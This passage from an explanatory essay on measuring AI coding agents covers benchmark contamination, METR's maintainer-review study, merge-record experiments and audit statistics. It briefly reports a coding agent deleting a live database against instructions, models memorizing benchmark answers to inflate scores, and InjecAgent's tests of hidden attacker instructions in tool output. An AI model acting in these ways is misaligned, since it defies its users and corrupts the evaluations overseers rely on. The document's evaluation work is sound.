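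These percentages imply that about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, were faulty. OpenAI hadn't audited 362 of the benchmark's tasks. An agent that solved everything except those 82 faulty tasks would score about 84%. The best score at the time was already 80.9%, so there was little room for real improvement.

Some models had also memorized answers, because developers train models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning included the parameter, which came from a later version of the software. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark built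 in a similar way.

OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro too. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. If so, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some are easy to pass because their tests check too little, and a model may pass others by guessing well or remembering the answer.

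OpenAI traces these faults to the original records. Issues and PRs come out of long exchanges between people, and the tests in a PR check one specific change rather than every valid solution. Like a human reviewer, a test suite can therefore be too strict, which lowers $a$, the share of good work accepted, or too lax, which raises $b$, the share of bad work accepted. It does apply the same standard to every agent, which helps with rankings, but an agent that has memorized more answers still has an unfair advantage.

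### METR's maintainer study

In March 2026, METR published a study of whether maintainers would merge code that passes SWE-bench Verified's tests. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. These three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

METR took existing solutions by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and submitted them as PRs to private copies of the projects. Each copy was restored to its state at the time of the issue. The maintainers reviewed the PRs on GitHub and either accepted them or requested changes. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written the code. METR randomly divided the scikit-learn reviews between the project's two maintainers.

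The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-generated PRs, apparently 265 that had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 that had failed. In its main analysis, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every failed PR. It considered this reasonable because, in a small check of 27 issues, it found only one where the tests had failed good code. But METR hadn't chosen those issues at random, and OpenAI's audit suggests that the tests fail good code more often on difficult tasks. If so, the maintainers would have accepted more AI-generated PRs than METR estimated.

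#### The human baseline

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches (sets of code changes) that the projects had really merged. They accepted only about 68% of them. A score of 68% is therefore as good as the original human work, and METR expresses each model's result as a share of it:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{\text{share the maintainers would merge}}{0.68}.$$

If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's solutions, for example, its adjusted score is 50%.

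The adjusted scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated test scores (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply an average test score of about 57.6% and an average merge rate of 22.7%, or 33.4% after adjustment. According to METR, maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-generated PRs that pass the tests.

The baseline comes from only 47 patches, and METR's margins of error don't include the uncertainty from that small sample. The true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would make the gap about 16 to 29 points. There is good evidence of a substantial gap, but its size is less certain.

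Many of the refused human patches needed only small changes. The maintainers rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and the human patches averaged about 90%. METR therefore tried a more generous measure that counted a patch as successful if the maintainer rated it above 80%. The adjusted scores were still only about half the test scores.

#### Reasons for rejection and trends

Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the code didn't work as intended, broke something else, or was of poor quality, for instance because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults that the tests had missed. With Claude Opus 4, many solutions that would previously have failed the tests fell short only on quality, and Claude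 Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved that quality. GPT-5's code quality was much weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the adjusted merge scores, but with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap narrowed over time. All three projects had a gap, of 18.3 points in scikit-learn, 23.3 in Sphinx and 43.1 in pytest. Since Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, the differences between projects could reflect how strict the individual reviewers were.

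#### What the conditions allow

In METR's study, each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas people usually revise their work before a project merges it. A rejection in the study is therefore closer to a request for changes than to a permanently closed PR, and METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write mergeable code. The issues were also old and small, and the human fixes changed about 17 lines on average.

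The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, though METR told them the code had passed tests. They may also have recognised some of the human patches. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

METR commissioned these reviews and paid the maintainers who did them, so the reviews are not third-party records. Running the reviews itself let METR give every model the same tasks and hide who wrote the code, which isn't possible with ordinary merge records. But the maintainers knew the code wouldn't be merged into their projects, and they might have judged a real submission differently.

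### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated METR's study with models released in 2026. The nearest follow-up is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 open-source developers wrote for projects they maintain, with criteria for what they would merge. Tests and language models apply the criteria, so no maintainer reviews the agent's code. Code that fails any essential criterion scores zero.

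In one task, the agent must send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines the old way. The output is the same, so the change would pass a test of the program's behaviour. It fails the maintainer's criteria because later redirecting the new function's output would split the message in two.

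Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) reports leading scores of 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra on a harder set of tasks, so newer models still often fall short of maintainers' written standards. But these are weighted scores on tasks Cognition chose for their difficulty, so they can't show whether METR's gap has narrowed.

FrontierCode also provides some evidence about the quality of merged code. In 80% of the version 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the PR the project merged. Reviewers often found cases that the merged version failed to handle, and in one project an automated audit found a security vulnerability.

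### Recorded failures and benchmark failures

Records can also show what a safety benchmark leaves out. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of public disclosures about AI agents from 2022 to September 2026. In one, a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything.

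The researchers compared the registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases that pairs each of 17 tools an agent might use with each of 62 attacks. In every case, a tool returns text containing an attacker's hidden instruction, to test whether the agent follows it.

| | Agent Incident Registry | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Failures without an attacker | 92 records, 87 of them with real harm | None |
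| Types of system, out of the registry's 12 | All 12 in scope | 3: office assistants, browser agents and coding agents |
| Attacks that the agent resisted | Seldom reported | Counted |
| Failure rate | Unknown, because nobody knows how often agents ran without incident | Can be calculated |

InjecAgent was designed to test one kind of attack, so it contains no accidents. An agent that deletes databases by accident could therefore get a perfect score on it. The comparison shows what someone who relied on InjecAgent alone would miss, but it doesn't establish that safety benchmarks in general neglect accidents. The researchers who made the comparison disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

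The registry has its own distortions. Real harm occurred in 24% of the records in which a generative AI agent acted, but that figure isn't the probability that an agent will cause harm. Of all 487 records, 285 are research demonstrations or responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities, and only 5 of those involved real harm. Many of the 285 came from people deliberately testing a system, so they aren't strictly third-party records. Kumar and colleagues recommend using the registry to find situations worth testing. A benchmark can then measure how often an agent fails in them.

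### Strengths and weaknesses

| | Third-party records | Curated benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Control of difficulty | Users choose the tasks, and nobody labels how hard they are | The evaluator chooses the tasks and can label them |
| Realism | Real requests, and reviewers who have to live with the result | Prepared tasks, usually with no chance to respond to feedback |
| Contamination | Low for new work, because no answer exists yet | High if the tasks and answers are public |
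| Speed | Days for a merge, weeks or months for later faults | Often a day or less once the benchmark exists |
| Cost | Cheap to collect, expensive to audit | Expensive to build, usually cheap to run |
| Rare harms | Can appear if there are enough cases and someone notices | Limited to what the designers thought of |
| Comparability between agents | Poor unless the tasks, users and projects are similar | Good if every agent has the same tasks and tools |

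The difficulty labels in SWE-bench Verified let analysts compare agents on short and long tasks separately. Annotators estimated that 196 of the 500 tasks would take a developer under 15 minutes and 45 would take over an hour. Analysts can also see from the labels that the benchmark has few long tasks, which they couldn't tell from an overall score.

Benchmarks also test agents on a fixed snapshot of a project. In a real project, other people keep changing the code while a PR waits for review, and the PR may conflict with their changes. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) describes AgenticFlict, a dataset that records such conflicts by replaying agents' PRs against the changing code. An agent whose code works on an older version could do well on SWE-bench and still leave a maintainer with conflicts to resolve.

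Keeping a benchmark private reduces contamination but makes it harder to check. Cognition doesn't plan to publish FrontierCode's tasks, so outsiders can't audit them as OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro. The projects behind the tasks are public, so an agent with internet access might still find the answers there. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* reports that Cognition gives a zero to runs it flags for consulting such sources.

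Curated benchmarks can produce results much faster than merge records. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks for Ruby on Rails, a tool for building websites, and published its score the day after the model's release, sooner than any merge record could have provided a comparable result. The 63 runs cost $75 in total. But the model succeeded in 58 runs, the same number as Claude Opus 5 and one more than Claude Fable 5, so this small benchmark couldn't separate the leading models by accuracy.

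Building a good benchmark takes far more work than running it. FrontierCode's first version has 150 tasks, and each took experts more than 40 hours to build. That adds up to at least 6,000 hours, or about three years for one full-time person. Evaluating agents from records avoids this initial work.

Records have an advantage over benchmarks in revealing rare harms because deployed agents perform far more tasks than a benchmark contains. Suppose an agent destroys data once in every 10,000 tasks. A 500-task benchmark has only a 5% chance of including even one such failure, while a million real tasks would produce about 100. Those failures are recorded only if people notice and report them. A benchmark designer who already suspects the problem can instead build tasks that provoke it and find it before anyone loses data.

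Benchmark scores aren't automatically comparable either. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, while Epoch AI uses 484. A model that solved 75% of 477 tasks would score 71.6% on all 500 if it failed the other 23. The software that connects a model to its tools matters even more. In 2024, GPT-4's score on an easier version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on that software.

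### Do the two methods rank agents alike?

A direct way to find out would be to rank the same agents twice, once by a benchmark and once by records, using tasks of the same types and difficulty. If the two rankings largely agreed, a quick benchmark could often replace a slow study of records. Spearman's rank correlation measures the agreement. If $d_i$ is the difference between agent $i$'s two ranks and there are $n$ agents without ties, then

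$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

It is 1 when the rankings are identical, $-1$ when one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

METR's study matched the tasks exactly but used commissioned reviews instead of records. METR also converted its results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a person would need to do the task.

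| Model | Time horizon by automated tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by the tests but ties for last by the maintainers' decisions. The correlation between the two rankings, adjusted for the tie, is about 0.46, which could easily occur by chance with only five models. METR also warns that the horizons are unstable because SWE-bench has so few long tasks. The table gives reason to doubt that the rankings always agree, but it can't show how often they differ.

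The closest test with real merge records was a natural experiment. On 12 June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 was released, a US export control directive cut off all customers' access to it for 19 days. Most of the affected developers switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 and compared them with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

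This difference-in-differences design measures how the merge rate of Fable 5's users changed when they lost and regained access, and subtracts the change among the other developers on the same days. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a holiday, cancels out. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of PRs merged within seven days by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3).

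Hua also studied developers who switched to newer Claude models at five upgrades in 2026. Their merge rate changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2). For upgrades where both models had SWE-Bench Pro scores, the newer model scored 5 to 18 points higher.

This is good evidence that a large benchmark gain needn't raise merge rates, but much weaker evidence that the better-scoring models wrote no better code. Of the merged PRs in a sample of 2,019, 95% were merged by the developers who opened them, so the outcome mostly reflects whether developers were satisfied with their own agents' work. Before the upgrades, 94.5% of PRs were already merged within a week, so the rate could rise by at most 5.5 percentage points. Hua also checked outcomes with more room to improve, such as merging within an hour and failing automated checks, and found no clear change in those either.

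Hua favors the explanation that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older model could already do. SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are harder. The results are also consistent with the benchmark's gains being partly illusory, which OpenAI's audit makes plausible.

Pooling the records would have been misleading. On seven Wednesdays in July and August, developers merged 91.7% of PRs that named Opus 4.8 and 89.2% of those that named Fable 5, although the benchmark ranked Fable 5 higher. When Hua compared PRs by the same developer in the same repository, the difference shrank to 0.9 percentage points and could easily have been due to chance.

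Companies that run agents can make similar comparisons with their own usage data. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a marketing page, reports that staff at Cursor noticed public benchmark scores and developers' reactions diverging, and built a private benchmark called CursorBench. In March 2026, Cursor published a chart to argue that CursorBench agrees better than public benchmarks with a measure of users' experience. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) gives approximate readings from that chart. Oddly, among the four models with both readings, the two with the highest benchmark scores have the worst user results. The readings or the stated direction of the scale may be wrong, so this data can't show whether Cursor's claim is right.

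No published study seems to have ranked several agents by both a benchmark and naturally occurring records on a matched mix of tasks. Hua matched the developers but not the tasks. METR did match the tasks, but it had to commission the reviews, so they were not naturally occurring records.

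## Designing an evaluation from records

An evaluator can combine a large record with commissioned reviews in one study. Suppose the evaluator wants to know what share of one agent's PRs a competent reviewer would find acceptable. The record supplies a merge decision for every PR, and paid reviewers judge a small random sample to estimate the error in those decisions.

### Decisions to make before looking at outcomes

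The evaluator first has to define "acceptable", because the definition can change the result a lot. In the maintainer study by METR (2026), the 68% acceptance rate for human patches would have been about 85% if patches had only needed to be 80% of the way to mergeable. In the example, a PR is acceptable if the reviewer would merge it after at most a few minutes of editing. The reviewers' instructions also have to cover correct code that comes without an explanation, since *Who Pays the Review Cost?* treats correctness and ease of review as separate qualities. In the example, reviewers judge only the code.

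The population is all 10,000 PRs that carry the agent's mark and were opened within a chosen three-month period, in repositories that accepted outside PRs throughout. Reviewers will see each PR as the agent first submitted it, so that later help from maintainers doesn't count in the agent's favour.

Maintainers get 30 days to merge a PR, and any PR still open after that counts as unmerged. Choosing this period after seeing the data is risky. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* found signs that developers changed Devin's code unusually early, but only in a time window chosen that way. The pattern didn't reappear in any of five tests on data held back for checking.

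The human baseline consists of PRs without agent marks from the same repositories and months, which the same reviewers will judge. Some of these PRs will contain hidden agent work. The same study estimated that 5.5% of a sample of 200 human-baseline PRs showed signs of AI-written code or descriptions that the AIDev dataset had missed.

Writing all this down in advance keeps the evaluator from choosing, even unintentionally, the version that gives the most interesting result. The survival study also cites an analysis that repeated one published study of software records in 3,072 defensible ways, fewer than 0.2% of which reproduced the original result.

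### Correcting the merge rate with an audit

Maintainers merged 7,000 of the 10,000 PRs, or 70%. The evaluator draws 400 at random, and new reviewers judge them without knowing who wrote them or whether maintainers merged them:

| | Acceptable | Not acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 212 | 72 | 284 |
| Not merged | 20 | 96 | 116 |
| Total | 232 | 168 | 400 |

The reviewers found 58% of the sample acceptable, although maintainers had merged 71% of it. The merge rate was therefore 13 points too high in the sample. Subtracting 13 points from the 70% merge rate for all the PRs gives an estimate that 57% of them were acceptable.

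Let $D_i$ be 1 if maintainers merged PR $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $J_i$ be 1 if the new reviewers judge it acceptable. With $N$ PRs in total and $n$ in the audit, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} D_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{audited}} (J_i - D_i) = 0.70 + (0.58 - 0.71) = 0.57.$$

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) develops the general form of this correction for scientists who have many machine-learning predictions and a few trusted measurements. In the example, the merge decisions take the place of the predictions. Survey statisticians already knew the version for averages under the name "difference estimator".

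The correction works because the evaluator chose the 400 PRs at random, so the average gap between $J$ and $D$ in the sample differs only by chance from the gap among all 10,000. Adding that gap to the merge rate cancels the merge rate's error, however large, apart from this chance difference. An evaluator who audited only merged PRs would have found 75% of them acceptable and learned nothing about the rejected ones. If a vendor had picked the 400, the correction could have taken almost any value.

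The audit also provides the two values missing from the earlier formula for estimating quality from a merge rate. Maintainers had merged 91% of the acceptable PRs in the sample ($a$) and 43% of the others ($b$). With these values, the formula gives 56%, nearly the same answer.

### How many cases to audit

The 95% confidence interval for the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{J-D}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_D}{N}},$$

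where $\sigma^2_{J-D}$ is the variance of the gap between the two judgements and $\sigma^2_D$ is the variance of the merge decisions. In the example, the margin is 4.6 points either way. Using the 400 judgements alone would give 58% with a margin of 4.8 points, so the other 9,600 merge decisions have added very little precision. The reason is that the reviewers disagreed with the maintainers about 92 of the 400 PRs. If they had disagreed only about 52, all of them merged but unacceptable, the margin would have been 3.4 points.

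When a record is even less accurate, the correction can make the estimate less precise than the audit alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by giving the record a weight $\lambda$, which depends on how well the record predicts the audit:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar J_{\text{audited}} + \lambda\,(\bar D_{\text{all}} - \bar D_{\text{audited}}).$$

The bars stand for averages. A weight of 0 leaves the record out, and a weight of 1 gives the original correction. The best weight in the example is about 0.55, which gives an estimate of 57.4% with a margin of 4.1 points. Reaching that margin without the record would take roughly 550 audits instead of 400.

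The evaluator should work out the size of the audit in advance. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that researchers who treat predictions as trusted measurements will plan samples that are too small. In the example, reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 770 audits with the best weight. Comparing the agent with people requires even more audits. If a similar audit of the human baseline gave 66%, the difference would be 9 points, with a margin of about 6.5 points.

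At half an hour each, 400 audits would take 200 hours and cost $10,000 at $50 an hour or $30,000 at $150. A better predictor than the merge decision would give the same precision with fewer audits. A language model could score all 10,000 PRs, for example, and the same formula would correct for its errors. But the evaluator must not train or adjust that model on the audited cases, because it would then look more accurate on them than on the rest.

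METR's study is a good model for organising the reviews. METR sent out the solutions in waves, each with solutions to different issues, so that maintainers didn't compare several attempts at the same issue side by side. It paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. The maintainers also reported how confident they were in each decision.

### What the audit cannot repair

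The 57% covers only submitted work, because an audit of public PRs cannot include attempts that users discarded. If users discarded another 5,000 attempts, of which 10% were acceptable, the agent's rate over everything it produced would be 41%.

The new reviewers can also be wrong in the same way. If they overlook serious faults in 5% of the PRs, the estimate will be 5 points too high, and auditing 4,000 PRs would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Running some of the code, as *Merged, Not Measured* did, could expose faults that reading misses. In a comparison between agents and people, reviewers' errors partly cancel if they affect both groups equally, but not if agents make mistakes that reviewers aren't used to looking for.

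If the reviewers can't assess 40 of the 400 cases, perhaps because the repositories no longer exist, the missing judgements alone could move the result by up to 10 percentage points. The evaluator should report that range, since deleted projects may well differ from the others.

### Why 5,000 pull requests can be worth 850

PRs from the same repository are related, as lines of code are, so the earlier formula for the effective sample size applies to them too. The effective sample size is the number of PRs divided by the design effect, $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is now the number of PRs per repository and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. For 5,000 PRs spread evenly over 100 repositories with $\rho = 0.1$, the design effect is $1 + 49 \times 0.1 = 5.9$, so the effective sample size is about 850. The margin around a 70% merge rate is then 3.1 points, compared with 1.3 if the PRs were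 unrelated.

Adding repositories helps far more than adding PRs from the same ones:

| PRs | Repositories | Design effect | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100 | 5.9 | 847 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10.9 | 917 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 1.9 | 2,632 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 1.1 | 909 |

With only 100 repositories, the effective sample size cannot exceed 1,000, however many PRs the evaluator collects. A thousand PRs from 500 repositories give about the same effective sample size as 10,000 PRs from 100 repositories.

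Studying only one repository can give misleading results, because repositories differ widely. In the survival study, developers later changed 17% of the lines that Copilot and similar agents added to a project called weave, and 93% of the lines that people added. In another project, mini-qr, they changed 73% of the agents' lines and 1% of the lines people added.

Whether the design effect applies depends on the claim. The audit's 4.6-point margin is correct for those 10,000 PRs, because the evaluator sampled them individually. A claim about how the agent would do in other repositories needs a wider margin. METR's intervals have this limitation. METR calculated them by resampling patches one at a time, so they don't account for many patches sharing an issue, or for all of them coming from three projects with four reviewers.

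### Randomly assigning tasks

Random assignment can make two agents' tasks comparable, whereas an audit only improves the measure of quality. Suppose a company has 600 tasks waiting and randomly assigns 300 to an agent and 300 to its staff. Reviewers then judge the results without knowing who did the work. Every assigned task counts, even if nobody opens a PR for it, so discarded work is included. If the agent submits 240 PRs and 160 are acceptable, its success rate is 53% of the 300 tasks, not 67% of the 240 PRs.

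Random assignment must come after the choice of tasks, and people must follow it. METR (2026) had trouble with this in a different experiment, which measured how AI affects developers' speed. The 57 developers proposed tasks, and chance decided whether they could use AI on each one. But 30% to 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

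Newly recruited developers took 4% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because the study is missing the tasks where developers expected AI to help most. To avoid this bias, METR is considering running shorter experiments with higher pay, using fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. The last option would probably make it harder to recruit developers who rely on AI.

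*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies a much larger example, an August 2024 customer service experiment on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao. The company randomly chose 302 of 647 service workers to supervise an AI agent on standard requests, while the other 345 handled all requests themselves. The data cover 680,676 chats.

On requests suitable for the agent, customers' ratings fell by 0.41 on a five-point scale, but the share of customers who came back about the same problem within a week did not clearly change. Customers rated only 17% of all chats, although this share was similar in both groups. An evaluator who hadn't chosen the main outcome in advance could have reported either a clear decline in quality or no detectable difference.

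The result also describes the agent and its supervisors together, because people took over in 65% of the agent's chats. Ratings for the supervisors' other chats rose by 0.09, apparently because the agent gave these workers more time for them. If Alibaba had randomly assigned individual chats within each worker's queue, the comparison chats would have benefited too, hiding part of the agent's effect.

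Wang and colleagues clustered their standard errors by worker because workers were randomly assigned. Such clustering is often unnecessary when each case is randomly assigned separately, as Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues explain for patent examiners.

Projects can also assign reviewers at random. This stops one agent from getting the lenient reviewers and makes the leniency design described earlier possible. Assigning reviewers takes less effort than assigning tasks, since the PRs arrive anyway, but it doesn't make the agents' tasks comparable.

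### Consent and reviewers' time

Maintainers agreed to look after their projects and customers wanted help with a problem, but neither group agreed to grade AI agents. An experiment can take up their time, while studying decisions they have already made does not.

The Linux kernel community's *Researcher Guidelines* sensibly allow researchers to study public messages and code without asking, but require full disclosure and the agreement of each developer involved for experiments on developers' behaviour. Sending a patch counts as interacting with developers, who have consented to receive contributions made in good faith but not deliberately flawed ones. The guidelines even discourage surveys, because surveys take up busy developers' time and give nothing back.

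By this standard, an evaluator can't send agents' PRs to real projects under invented human names to see which maintainers merge. This would also break many projects' rules. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study that found AI policies in 118 of GitHub's 1,000 most-starred repositories, and 51% of those policies required contributors to disclose AI use. Blind review is still possible if reviewers agree in advance not to be told who wrote the code, as they did for METR, which used private copies of projects.

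Even honest submissions take reviewers' time. An experiment that sends volunteers 1,000 extra PRs, each taking 15 minutes to review, uses 250 hours of their work. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) quotes a mentor who used to enjoy reviewing newcomers' mistakes but now felt they were "doing free work for robots". The paper also estimates that, across 294 repositories, the merge rate for one-time contributors in 2025 was 18% lower than earlier trends predicted. Extra test submissions could make it even harder for newcomers to get attention.

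*Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* (2026) recommends that studies sending automated messages about stalled PRs limit the number of messages, be open about the automation, and let recipients opt out. An experiment with agents' PRs should do at least as much, and preferably pay the reviewers.

Customers need protection as well, since they usually can't choose who answers them. Alibaba gave every AI chat a human supervisor, but in 954 chats, software called in the supervisor only after detecting frustration or doubt. Customers rated these chats 0.93 points lower than similar chats handled entirely by people, and were 6 percentage points more likely to come back about the same problem. An experiment should therefore give customers a quick way to reach a person and have a rule for stopping early if the agent does too much harm.

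### Access to private records

The Alibaba study was possible only because the company shared its records, and one of the researchers works there. Lin and colleagues suggest independent replication, outside audits, and controlled access to data. An outside evaluator could write the analysis, run it on the company's computers, and take away only totals. The evaluator should also draw the audit sample, for the same reason that a vendor shouldn't pick the 400 PRs.

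Private records can reveal a lot about people. Alibaba's included full chat transcripts, workers' ages and genders, and logs of their clicks and typing. An evaluator seldom needs all of this and can ask the company to remove names and order details before anyone reads the transcripts. Workers should know whether the results could affect their pay.

Public records need some care too. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues list ethical approval as "not applicable" to their study of public pull requests, which is reasonable for counts across hundreds of projects. But a table naming the maintainers who merged the most faulty code could damage their reputations, even if every entry is already public. Reporting results for groups of reviewers is usually enough.

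### What a published result must state

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* gives a detailed checklist for studies of merged code. A result based on any kind of record should state at least:

- the claim, the outcome measure and any definition of "acceptable", and whether the evaluator fixed them before seeing the outcomes
- the agent, its version if known, and how the evaluator identified its work
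- the projects or customers, the dates, every filter, and how many cases each filter removed
- the denominator, including what happened to open, abandoned and unreviewed cases
- the follow-up period
- the human baseline, and an estimate of how much AI-assisted work it contains
- the size of the audit, who drew the sample, who judged it, what they knew, and how often they agreed
- the confidence interval, the number of repositories or other clusters, and the smallest difference the study could have detected
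- how the result changes under other defensible choices, ideally as a specification curve
- who supplied the data, who paid for the study, and whether the people who did the reviewing agreed to take part
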